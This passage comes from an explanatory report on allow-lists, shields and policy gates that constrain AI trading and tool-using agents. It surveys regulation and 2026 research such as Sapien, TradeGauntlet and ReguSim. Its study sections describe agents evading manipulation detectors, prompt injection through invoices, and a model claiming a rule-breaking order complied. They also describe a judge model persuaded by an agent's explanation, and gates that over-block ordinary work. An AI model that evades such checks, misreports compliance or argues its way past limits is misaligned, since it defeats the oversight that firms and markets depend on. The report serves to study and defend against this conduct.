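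ESMA objected that this lets a broker influence the price in an auction, although the broker may not do so directly during the rest of the day. It was most concerned about closing auctions, because they can determine the day's closing price, and it wanted auction rules at least as strict as those for ordinary trading. The AMF answered that ESMA had seen no problem with the same auction rules in 2018. It also argued that any order in an auction can affect the price, even if it doesn't trade, and so can cancelling an order or deciding not to send one. If that is right, brokers cannot strictly follow ESMA's recommendation that orders have no impact.

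Euronext has also made auctions harder to manipulate. Since 2015 it has set the price at a random moment within a 30-second window, so a broker cannot be sure of placing the last order before the auction ends. This makes a late surprise order less likely to work, but it does not limit the size of orders.

Exact limits give even less protection to shares that trade only in auctions. For these shares, the broker must merely avoid orders that go against the underlying trend. They usually trade little, so a single order can make a large difference.

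A gate cannot check "exceptional care" or "best efforts". It could estimate the auction price with and without the agent's order, and refuse the order if the two prices differed by more than, say, 0.2%. One of the inspected firms had set its own numerical limits for auctions, although the AMF did not require any. But a firm that chooses 0.2% cannot know whether the AMF would consider a smaller movement significant. The AMF has an internal model for detecting large price effects, but the decision contains no threshold that a firm could copy.

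The vague wording is useful because it lets people judge case by case, whereas a fixed percentage might be too strict for a share that trades twice a day and too loose for a large company's shares. If nobody is willing to turn the standard into a number, it is safer to keep the agent out of auctions and have a person place those orders.

### Supervision in place of tighter limits

The AMF's main defence was that it could watch the brokers closely. Every order under a French contract carries an identifying flag, the exchange sends the AMF its order files daily, and the AMF uses a model to look for suspicious price movements. A broker that keeps to the limits can still be prosecuted for manipulating the market. In the AMF's view, ESMA's 2017 recommendations didn't account for national regulators' ability to supervise.

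ESMA welcomed the flags, which it had not asked for, but did not accept that better supervision could compensate for inadequate limits. AMAFI, the French association of financial market firms, called this position "dogmatic". It said that nobody had observed market abuse linked to a liquidity contract and that ESMA had never produced a study comparable to the AMF's.

The second complaint is fair, because ESMA did not show that trading 25% of average volume is safe but 30% is dangerous. The absence of known abuse is weaker evidence than AMAFI suggests, because the AMF's inspectors were not looking for manipulation and its researchers were studying liquidity and compliance. The flags were also incomplete at first. One broker supplied no data identifying its contract orders throughout the six-month review, although the other firms' reporting improved.

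A limit in a gate stops an order before it can affect anyone, while a flag helps a supervisor find an order later. The flags made the AMF's review possible, so without them there would be even less evidence about where the limits should be. An AI agent's orders should carry a similar flag however tight its limits are. The agent would still need limits, because it could trade a lot before a supervisor opened the next day's file.

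### The rules in 2026

The AMF adopted the new practice on June 22, 2021, and it took effect on July 1. AMAFI (2024) still treated that decision as the current rule in its September commentary on the industry's standard contract. It probably still applies in 2026, but accepted practices come up for regular review, so firms should check with the AMF before relying on these figures.

Trading outside the French limits is not illegal in itself, but it makes a company worth more than €1 billion liable for France's financial transaction tax on any net purchases that day. An earlier version of AMAFI's standard contract let a company authorise its broker to trade outside the AMF's limits. The 2024 version removes that option, so the voluntary limits now work much more like an allow-list for brokers who use the contract.

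## How allow-lists are built for AI agents

The lists described so far rely on people to read and follow the conditions. An AI agent needs a mechanism that makes it keep to a list. Researchers have built several, mostly for agents that move objects, run software or send emails. These mechanisms differ in whether they list acceptable changes to the world or acceptable actions, and in what happens when the agent tries to do something unlisted.

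### Penalties for unlisted changes

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed an allow-list of the changes an AI agent may make to the world. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and nobody can write down everything it might break. Turner's design therefore lists a few acceptable kinds of change and penalises the agent for any other.

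The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each one is a vase, a chair and so on. It learns which changes are acceptable from examples, such as videos. Suppose it is 90% sure that an object is a vase, then bumps into it and becomes 90% sure that it is a pile of shards. Most of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards", and unless the examples included breaking vases, the agent loses reward in proportion to the probability that moved.

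Turner tested an allow-list in 100 small simulated rooms. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the allow-list broke none when its sensors were reasonably accurate.

Turner himself had raised the most serious objection, which he called clinginess. The penalty applies to changes in the world, whoever causes them, so the agent has a reason to stop people from breaking vases too. It might even lock everything away. One critic found this damning because a safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved AI behave badly. Another suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner doubted that this was enough, because people react to what an agent does and the agent would still be penalised for their reactions.

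Critics also worried about offsetting, where an agent cures some patients and kills as many others to keep its overall impact low. Turner thought that solving clinginess would also solve this problem, because the people the agent saves will go on to break things, and only a clingy agent has a reason to prevent that.

A list learned from examples also rules out useful things that nobody demonstrated. An agent that has seen red tiles painted blue has no permission to paint blue ones yellow. If it generalises more freely, it might see a traffic light turn from red to green and infer that it may turn lights from green to red. Turner saw no good solution to this. He suggested letting the agent propose additions to the list, as long as it gained nothing from having them approved.

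The objection most relevant to trading was about an agent told to make money, which it cannot do without affecting other people. The critic argued that the agent would need a detailed model of its user's values to know, for example, that it may exploit some quirks of the stock market but may not hack a bank. Turner replied that his penalty was a second line of defence for an agent whose goals were slightly wrong. He was fairly confident that it would help in the short to medium term, but doubted that it would keep working in much more capable systems.

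A list of acceptable effects would be very hard to write for a trading agent, because almost any purchase can move the price a little and the agent would have to judge which movements were acceptable. With a list of acceptable orders, whoever writes the list makes that judgement instead.

### The price of a penalty

Turner's agent maximises its reward minus the penalty, so it will make an unlisted change if the reward is large enough. If an unlisted trade would earn $5,000 and the penalty is $3,000, the agent makes the trade. A penalty of $10,000 would stop that trade but not one worth $12,000, so the designer has to guess the largest profit that will ever be available. A gate refuses both trades. The advantage of a penalty is that an honest but unlisted trade can still go ahead if it is valuable enough.

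A gate that replaces an agent's forbidden actions has to stay on after training, even if the agent lost reward each time the gate replaced an action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) warn that an agent trained with this penalty may still choose forbidden actions. They also allow a version without the penalty, where the agent receives the reward for the replacement action. That agent never has to learn to avoid forbidden actions, which is harmless only while the gate is working.

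### Shields

The gate that Alshiekh and colleagues designed is a shield. The designer supplies the rules and a rough model of what the environment might do after each action. The model needs no probabilities. A program then builds the shield as follows:

1. It combines the rules and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game records whatever the rules need to remember about the past.
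2. It finds the winning states, from which the agent can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does.
3. In each state, it allows exactly those actions that lead to another winning state.

If g is the current state, l is the latest observation, δ gives the next state and W is the set of winning states, the agent may choose any action in {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}. Because g is updated after every action, the shield maps the history so far to a set of allowed actions.

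Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks any command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add six litres and fill the tank.

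Looking ahead also matters in trading. Rule 10b-18 lets a company buy one block that exceeds its usual volume limit if it buys nothing else that day. A shield for this condition needs three states, if we ignore the rule's other conditions and assume that blocks trade immediately and the agent cannot cancel bids.

| State | Actions allowed next |
|---|---|
| No purchases and no bids waiting | Wait, post an ordinary bid, or buy a block |
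| Ordinary bid posted | Wait, or post another ordinary bid |
| Block bought | Wait |

The agent enters the second state as soon as it posts a bid, even if nobody has sold to it yet. If it then bought a block, a seller could accept the waiting bid a minute later, and the company would breach the condition without sending another order. A check that covered only completed purchases would allow the block purchase.

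A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it isn't allowed. The second method also works with an agent that has finished training. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked one that is allowed.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every breach and refuses an action only if it could lead to a breach in some environment that fits the model. Both results depend on the model. If the pipe can deliver three litres a second and the model assumes less, the tank may overflow even though the shield works as designed. In the buyback example, the model only has to allow for a waiting bid being accepted at any time. A rule about the agent's effect on prices would need a model of how other traders respond, which is much harder to get right.

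### Gates for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or transferring money. Several systems from 2026 put a policy engine between the agent and its tools to check each call against a set of rules.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial allow-list for AI agents in March. Engineers write rules in a language called Cedar, and the gateway blocks every call unless at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. In one example, a refund agent may issue refunds below $500. An engineer could similarly permit buyback purchases below a price ceiling and forbid all purchases in a closed period, and the ban would override the permission whenever both rules applied.

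Cedar's policy engine evaluates each request separately, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation when permissions depend on earlier actions. For example, a $500 limit on each refund does not limit how many refunds the agent makes. To enforce a daily volume limit, the engine needs memory or another component that supplies the running total.

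*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine, built at Google, that keeps track of an agent's earlier calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme. A language model first turns the request into rules: the agent must read the list of invoices, and may then pay Acme an amount on that list. This model sees only the request and the tools' documentation, so misleading text in an invoice cannot change the rules. The engine converts the rules into a state machine, much like a shield, and allows a call only if it continues a permitted sequence.

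The researchers compared this engine with a plain list of permitted tools. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the attacker could still reach a harmful goal under the rules.

| | No rules | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals ruled out, short tasks | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Harmful goals ruled out, long tasks | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time per long task | 548 seconds | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

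The extra restrictions only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. In a subset of long tasks run with four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without any rules. Sapien's agents also completed more long tasks than agents with the plain list. A plain list must permit a tool for every purpose or not at all, so the model writing it often left out tools the task later needed. With detailed conditions, the model could permit a tool for a narrow purpose. The same choice arises in a trading list, where permission to buy below a price ceiling is safer than permission to buy at any price and more useful than a ban on buying.

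Most of the harmful goals that Tiffany and colleagues failed to rule out depended on meaning, such as whether an email accurately summarised a document. Code can check who receives the email, but not whether the summary is accurate.

*Trident* (2026) divides the rules according to who may change them. An administrator writes a root policy that neither the agent nor its user can override. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model writes a narrower ceiling on the agent's permissions for the task. During the task, templates can add narrow permissions within the ceiling, such as one payment of up to $5,000 to an account that the engine fills in from the firm's vendor records. The user can also confirm new rules or approve a single call above the ceiling, but only within the root policy.

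A bank could use the same layers for a buyback. The root policy would contain the legal conditions, the ceiling would contain the programme's published size and dates, and the templates would take the day's price and volume limits from market data. The agent should not supply these figures. *NOMOS* (2026) applies this rule in its gate, which accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages but ignores the agent's claims.

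Rules written in advance can work badly on new tasks. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft rules from example tasks and known attacks, then used a solver to search for cases where the rules broke fixed safety requirements. On tasks similar to the examples, one agent completed 60%, compared with 77% without the rules. With rules developed on a different set of tasks, it completed only 10%. No attacks succeeded under those rules, but few firms would keep rules that blocked so much ordinary work.

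### When no rule applies or the gate fails

A gate may deny unlisted actions by default and still let everything through when it fails. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product whose documentation recommends refusing calls when the policy engine doesn't respond, but whose default setting lets those calls proceed and records an alert. A firm that keeps this setting could therefore have an unrestricted agent during an outage, however carefully it wrote its allow-list.

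An alert sent after a trade cannot undo it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the same point about irreversible actions in general: a refusal enforces a limit only if it comes before the action. Withholding the result from the agent afterwards does not enforce the limit.

Typing errors also affect the two kinds of list differently. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which covers Anthropic's coding agent, a wholly invalid deny-list blocks nothing, whereas allow-lists generally stay closed. The handbook recommends an allow-list for any restriction that must hold even if its own settings contain a mistake.

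*Brain API* (2026) reports a subtler error from a test of its system on Cedar's example rules. The rules were written correctly, but the system let the agent do anything that no rule forbade. "Permit" rules therefore had no effect, and the allow-list worked as a deny-list.

Allowing unlisted actions can be reasonable. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, does so for coding agents, which run too many different commands to list. Its engine records where confidential data has gone. It lets an agent upload a harmless report but blocks the same command after the agent has copied confidential data into the report. On two benchmarks, it stopped every attack whose actions it could trace and wrongly interrupted 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. An allow-list is more practical for a trading agent because an exchange accepts only a few kinds of message.

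### What a gate can enforce

A gate knows the history and the proposed action, but not what the agent will do next. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules it can enforce with that information. The gate has to block every violation and leave compliant behaviour alone. Ray's main theorem says that it can do both exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every violation becomes certain at some particular action, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
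- The gate has enough memory to recognise that action when the agent proposes it.

The memory in this theorem consists of a finite set of states, some stored values and some counters. The gate allows an action only if the history including that action contains no violation. A daily cap satisfies both conditions, because the gate can add each new order to the shares already bought. The gate can also enforce a rule against sending anything after a user withdraws permission.

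A gate cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The confirmation could always arrive later, so the rule is never definitely broken. Blocking payments in advance would also stop those that would have been confirmed. For the same reason, a gate cannot enforce a rule that underwriters must eventually close a short position. An engineer could replace this rule with one whose violation can be detected when it happens, such as a cap on the size of the position.

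A gate also cannot make an agent act. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) sort actions into those that are forbidden, required, permitted, or in need of a person's confirmation. In their example, a calendar agent must email everyone involved after moving a meeting. A gate can refuse all other actions until the agent sends the emails, but it cannot send them if the agent stops working. A buyback gate could likewise refuse further purchases until the company has reported the earlier ones, but it could not file the report.

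The theorem assumes that the gate has the correct answer to every question in the rules. It is easy to check whether an order exceeds $40.10, but deciding whether the order is meant to mislead other traders requires a judge, and any judge will make mistakes. Ray tested 23 AI judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones. When he tuned one of the judges to miss no more than 10% of harmful instructions, it blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything. This is partly because the test had few harmful examples, and establishing a lower error rate takes more data.

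Another assumption is that refusing an action has no effect of its own. This is often false in a market. For example, refusing to cancel a waiting bid can leave the bid above a falling price ceiling.

Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 test cases with and without a gate that relied on a fallible judge. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 cases and only with it in five. A bank that tests a gate on old trading records will miss some of its effects, because those records don't show what the agent would have tried after a refusal.

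Even exact rules can be hard to check in advance. The number of shares bought today can only go up, and Ray shows that a program can analyse rules built from such counters, although the analysis may take a long time. A trading position can also go down, and if rules depend on two counters of this kind with no upper limit, no program can determine in every case whether the rules would ever refuse anything. Capping both positions would avoid this problem, which is another reason to include position limits in a trading allow-list.

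### Forbidding as little as possible

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) set a risk budget and look for the shield that forbids as little as possible within it, since a shield that refused every action would be safe but useless. Their shield always allows the agent to halt and hand control to a person.

The designer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files and whether somebody has confirmed the task. Each combination of facts is a state. Records of past behaviour show how often each action led from one state to another. These frequencies are only estimates of the true probabilities, so the method assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

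Suppose an action has two possible outcomes and misfired in 12% of 4,000 recorded uses. To be 95% confident in the estimates for all 100 combinations of state and action together, the designer has to allow for a misfire rate of up to about 15.2%. If an action has too few records, they can't rule out any probability for any of its possible outcomes, so the shield blocks the action if one of those outcomes is too dangerous.

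Let V_k(s) be the highest possible risk of harm within k more actions, starting from state s. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 once the agent has halted. Otherwise,

V_k(s) = max over allowed actions a and plausible probabilities q of Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′).

This calculation assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous action the shield allows. The resulting limit therefore applies to any agent, and a firm can replace its model without recalculating the shield. The algorithm for choosing the shield has five steps:

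1. Allow every action in every state.
2. Calculate the worst-case risk from the starting state, and stop if it is within the budget.
3. For each state, find the most dangerous action still allowed and calculate how much the risk would fall without it.
4. If removing one of these actions would bring the risk within the budget, remove it. Otherwise, remove the one that reduces risk most relative to how often a competent agent uses it. In either case, prefer removals that leave a route to the goal.
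5. Return to step 2.

The process always ends with a shield that meets the budget, because in the worst case it removes everything except halting. It evaluates one removal at a time, so it may miss a less restrictive combination.

Baheri and Wei first tested the algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid with a dangerous area in the middle. With a risk budget of 10%, the shield guaranteed a risk of at most 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. It forbade about half of all state-action combinations, but would have forbidden only a quarter if the method had used all the available data. The shield was the least restrictive one the algorithm could justify from limited evidence, but it was still much stricter than the true risk required.

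In a simulated file system, a simpler version of the algorithm forbade 4.2% of combinations, while a rule that banned anything with fewer than ten recorded uses forbade 80.2%. Another shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact, so it forbade nothing, and a hostile agent caused harm every time.

The researchers then tested their shield on seven agents, six of them based on language models. No agent caused harm in 1,050 runs with the shield, while the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of runs without it. One agent's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because after a refusal it obtained the confirmation it had skipped. The weakest model never completed the task with or without the shield.

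These guarantees would be harder to obtain in a market. The method assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the past that affects the future, and that the environment responds to an action the same way whichever agent takes it. But other traders may recognise an agent's pattern and adapt to it. The method also assumes that halting is always safe, but an agent that halts with a large short position can still lose money, and its unfilled orders can still execute. A trading agent's allow-list would therefore need a safe way to cancel orders and reduce positions before the agent stops.

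## Tests of trading agents behind order checks

Researchers have only recently begun to test AI traders behind order checks. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test so far in *TradeGauntlet*. They built a small simulated market and ran 1,680 trading sessions in it with two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### The simulated market

The market has a single security and one account under test. The rest of the book consists of background orders, 10 lots at each of three prices on either side, which the simulator renews every second. In some sessions, the background prices respond to the balance of the book,

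I = (B − A) / (B + A),

where B and A are the quantities waiting to buy and to sell, including the agent's own orders. In one version, prices move up two ticks (a tick is the smallest price step) when I exceeds 0.4, and down two when it falls below −0.4. A large enough buy order can therefore raise the price before anyone trades with it, which gives a spoofer something to exploit.

Each session lasts 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model receives the book, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and it replies with new orders. Its task is either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker while keeping its position within 30 lots. In half the sessions, the prompt also includes a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

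The researchers ran some sessions without a gate and others with one of two gates:

- The per-order gate refuses an order for more than twice the normal depth, which is the median quantity that other traders have waiting at the best bid and ask. It also refuses an order at a third price level on the same side of the book, and an order that would trade against one of the account's own.
- The aggregate gate makes the same checks and also caps the account's total waiting orders on each side at twice the normal depth.

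The extra cap matters because a gate that checks each order separately would refuse one order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots at the same price. Both gates can also refuse new orders from an account that has cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders, although the account can always cancel existing orders. Both gates are deny-lists because they accept any order without these faults.

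After each session, a detector searched the record for patterns resembling spoofing or layering, and for self-matches, where the account is both buyer and seller in the same trade.

### What the gates stopped

Neither model raised an alert on the buying task. Sonnet bought nearly all of the 40 lots and Haiku about 60% of them. The aggregate cap lowered Haiku's figure by about five percentage points.

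In market making, every alert was for a self-match. In the table, a session's fills are the smaller of lots bought and lots sold.

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
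| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

A self-match happened when the model posted a new order that crossed one of its own old ones. This was probably an oversight, but in a real market it would create a trade without changing who owns the security, as when French brokers bought single shares from themselves.

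The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's fills by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. The limit on price levels accounted for 63 of the gate's 89 rejections, self-matching for 16 and the aggregate cap for nine. Without a gate, Sonnet could quote at any number of prices, yet it never set off the layering alert that such a limit is meant to prevent. A gate that blocked only self-matches would have dealt with every alert in the study, probably with a much smaller loss of fills. Nandi and colleagues did not test such a gate, and rejection counts are not an exact measure of the fills lost to each check, because a rejection changes what the model does next.

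The reminder had a smaller downside for Sonnet, reducing alerts without a detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and adding it lost Haiku 2.8 lots per session with no detectable benefit. A firm that changes models would therefore have to retest its prompt.

### Why zero alerts can mean very little

Sonnet raised no alerts behind the gate, but the 16 self-match rejections show that it still submitted orders that would have traded against its own. The detector received only orders that the gate had accepted, so it could not have found a self-match whatever the model did.

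Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for large displays of orders. Suppose the gate caps an account's waiting orders on one side at m times the normal depth, and the detector alerts at k times the normal depth. The depth can change between orders, so the detector uses the highest depth recorded for the group of orders it is examining. When the gate accepts the last order in the group, the total is at most m times the depth at that moment. After that, the total can only fall, as orders trade or the account cancels them. If m is smaller than k, the total can never reach the alert level.

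In the study, the gate's limit was twice the normal depth (m = 2) and the detector's threshold was three times the normal depth (k = 3). With a normal depth of 10 lots, the gate would stop the account at 20 lots, before it reached the detector's threshold of 30. This guarantee holds for any agent, including one trying to manipulate the price.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with a simple script that splits a large display into several smaller orders. They ran it on 40 price paths and checked the results with two versions of the detector.

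| Gate | Alerts when the detector judged orders separately | Alerts when it added them together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Per-order | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Aggregate | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The script is the same throughout. The zeros in the middle column come from a weak detector and the zero at the bottom right comes from the gate, so none of them is evidence of whether the trader is honest.

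Sonnet refused all 240 of the researchers' requests to design trading that would evade the detector. But an automated search found trading schedules that gained from moving prices without raising an alert.

A firm that wants to know how its agent behaves should therefore count the orders the gate refuses as well as the alerts. Otherwise, it might switch to a model that attempts ten times as many forbidden trades and see no change in its alerts. It could also run the agent without the gate in a simulator, where bad orders harm nobody.

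### What the checks cost honest traders

The same study measured how the aggregate gate, including its limit on cancellations, affected the trading volume of scripted traders with legitimate goals. The figures are average lots traded in 12-minute sessions.

| Scripted trader | No gate | Aggregate gate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer following a schedule | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0% |
| Small market maker | 31.1 | 31.1 | 0% |
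| Large market maker | 56.5 | 48.6 | 14% |
| Market maker that requotes every five minutes | 66.3 | 47.6 | 28% |

The gate reduced the large market maker's trading much more in sessions of an hour, from an average of 301 lots to 74, a drop of 75%. An honest market maker replaces its quotes as prices change, so it cancels most of what it posts and soon exceeds the 90% limit. In a 12-minute session, this could happen only near the end. Over an hour, the gate repeatedly locked the market maker out temporarily. The rule against frequent cancellation, an obvious entry for a deny-list against spoofing, mainly restricted a trader that wasn't spoofing, and most of this effect didn't appear in the short test.

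Small changes to a limit can also have large effects. Halving the aggregate cap to the normal depth of 10 lots stopped a market maker that always quoted 12 lots from trading at all, but did not affect the small market maker.

In another set of runs, the market maker that requoted every five minutes lost 31% of its volume, but its profit did not change detectably and it held a smaller position on average. The large market maker's estimated loss of profit was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

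These figures come from a market that the researchers designed, with price responses that they chose or fitted to one day of Nasdaq data from 2012. They also wrote the honest traders, the detector and the gates. The percentages would be different on a real exchange, but the gap between the results of a 12-minute test and an hour-long one is a reason to doubt short trials.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the gate

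The models in TradeGauntlet received a task and at most one sentence about conduct. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models explicit trading rules and counted how often the models tried to break them.

The model starts each session with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. It may buy, sell, sell short (sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less), close a short position or do nothing. A program then checks the order and either executes it in full or rejects it. The rules are simplified versions of real market rules, plus two invented sets.

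| Setting | Short selling | Daily price limit | Selling shares bought the same day | Cap on total exposure when selling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Hong Kong | Yes | None | Yes | 2 times equity |
| Mainland China | No | 10% | No | Not applicable |
| Lax | Yes | None | Yes | 5 times equity |
| Strict | No | 3% | No | Not applicable |

The strict setting also limits each position to 1% of equity. In every setting, the price jumps by about 15% on the fourth day and drops by about 15% on the seventh, so a model that ignores the price limits will soon run into them. Prices follow a preset path regardless of orders, so the simulator can test whether a model follows explicit rules but not whether its trading would manipulate a market.

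Luo and colleagues varied the model's stated goal and told it to be either conservative or aggressive. Three models completed enough sessions for a comparison.

| Model | Orders rejected | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.9% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 18.9% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

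Astra appears to be the most compliant, but it also traded least, and the averages count a session without orders as having no rejections. If we leave those sessions out, the rejection rates are about 15% for Astra, 13% for Fable and 23% for Kimi, so Astra falls behind Fable. The effect is greatest under the conservative instruction, where Astra placed no orders in 85% of sessions. Its rejection rate there was only 3.2% overall, but about 21% in the dozen or so sessions where it did trade. A firm that chose its trading agent by counting rejections might pick the one that trades least.

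Some rejections were not entirely the models' fault, because the standard prompt left out a few facts that the program used, such as how many shares the model had bought that day. When the researchers supplied these facts, the rejection rates of Astra and Fable hardly changed, but this is weak evidence because there were only two sessions per combination of settings.

In one case, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had all the information it needed to see its mistake. It noted that a Chinese share had risen 15.4% to $118.10, well beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price, above the permitted maximum of $112.53, and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

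Stating the rules in the prompt helps. Without them, the share of DeepSeek's orders that broke a market rule rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. But when Luo and colleagues kept the rules in the prompt and replaced the normal gate with the lax one, the lax gate let through 305 orders in 150 sessions that the normal gate would have refused.

Another test examined whether a separate AI model could do the gate's job. The model was given the rules, the state of the account and the proposed order, and decided whether to accept the order. Fable wrongly accepted eight of 128 forbidden orders. When it was also given the trading model's explanation, it wrongly accepted 19. An instruction to check every limit and every factual claim reduced that to two. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models, but Fable's result supports the worry about letting an agent exceed its limits by giving a reason.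 This problem doesn't arise for a price limit or a cash balance, because ordinary code can check those without reading any explanation.

### Shrinking an order instead of refusing it

A gate can also reduce an order to a permitted size. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, using recorded prices for Bitcoin and Ether futures from September to December 2025. Most of the team works at the crypto trading firm True Trading. Their gate tightens its limits when the market is volatile, when the account has lost money, or when the agent relies on software from a doubtful source. In one example, an agent requests five times leverage, and the gate removes the leverage and reduces the position.

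The researchers mixed forbidden requests into the ordinary orders and compared their gate with fixed limits of the usual kind.

| Gate | Largest fall in account value | Forbidden requests that got through | Legitimate orders blocked | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 100% | 0% | 1.4 microseconds |
| Fixed limits | 12% | 88% | 1.1% | 1.9 microseconds |
| Adaptive, exposure limits only | 3.3% | 76% | 0% | 2.5 microseconds |
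| Adaptive, all checks | 3.2% | 73% | 0% | 10.3 microseconds |

Running every check delays an order by about a hundred-thousandth of a second. That could matter to the fastest trading firms, but not to a language model that takes seconds to decide.

The other results are less impressive than they look. The figure of zero blocked orders seems to count only outright refusals, so it would not include an order cut by four-fifths. The strategy also lost money on average with or without the gate. Trading less reduces the losses of a losing strategy, so this test cannot show how much the gate would reduce the profits of a good one. The gate still let through 73% of forbidden requests, partly because the researchers had tuned it to avoid blocking legitimate orders. A strict allow-list would stop many more forbidden requests but would probably also block more legitimate orders.

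### Proving that an order complies

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes releasing an order only after a computer has proved that it meets the rules. The proof would use Lean, a programming language whose checker can verify mathematical proofs.

A compliance officer would write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades worth more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital, and an AI model called Aristotle would translate it into Lean. When the agent proposed a trade, another program would combine the order and the firm's current figures into a statement for Lean to check. If the firm had $40 million available, a purchase of 50,000 shares at $75 would cost $3.75 million and pass. At $85, it would cost $4.25 million, which is over the $4 million limit, and be blocked. The design is an allow-list because an order without a proof would never reach the market.

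Rashie promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty", but the paper reports no trading experiment. It supports its claim of microsecond speed with Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for permission rules, in which checking a request against a Lean model took five microseconds on average. Those tests did not involve trades or financial rules. The paper proposes starting with a trial in which Lean checks an agent's actions afterwards and people compare the results with their own judgements. Without such a trial, we don't know how often the translations into Lean would be wrong.

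Translation is the weak point, as the paper acknowledges. Lean can prove that an order meets the translated rule, but not that the translation matches what the compliance officer meant. "Available daily capital" might refer to the money the firm had that morning or to what remains after subtracting its pending orders, and Lean would accept either version. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) likewise warns that using a language model to translate policies introduces unpredictability into a part of the system that should behave the same way every time. A firm could reduce this risk by translating each rule once, having a person review the result and then freezing it.

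The figures in the statement also have to be right. The paper's example is an order to buy 50,000 Apple shares at whatever price the market offers, so the cost is unknown until the order trades. Lean could prove only that an estimate of the cost is within the limit.

A theorem prover adds little for a rule as simple as the buyback price ceiling, since an engineer can write the comparison in one line. Proofs would be more useful for checking a whole set of rules in advance. Amazon, for instance, used Lean to prove that a ban in Cedar always overrides a permission. A bank could similarly try to prove that no sequence of permitted orders can exceed its daily volume limit.

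### No test inside a real safe harbour

None of these studies used the conditions of Rule 10b-18, the EU exemptions or an accepted market practice. No published study appears to have run an AI agent confined to an actual safe harbour and measured how well it traded or whether it still moved the price.

The closest work is on accelerated share repurchases, in which a company hires a bank to buy back its shares quickly. The company pays the bank roughly the average market price over the period, often minus a small discount, and the bank profits if it buys the shares for less. The bank can choose, within limits, when the programme ends. Guéant, Manziuk and Pu (2019), in *Accelerated Share Repurchase and other buyback programs*, trained neural networks to manage these contracts, and noted that many programmes forbid buying more than a certain percentage of daily volume.

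Corti, Daluiso and Pallavicini (2026), in *Optimal strategy and deep hedging for share repurchase programs*, used neural networks both to buy the shares and to hedge the bank's risk. In their model, the contract sets a daily minimum and maximum for the buyback. Market regulation also caps the daily total of buyback and hedging trades, so a bank that uses up this allowance on the buyback may be unable to hedge.

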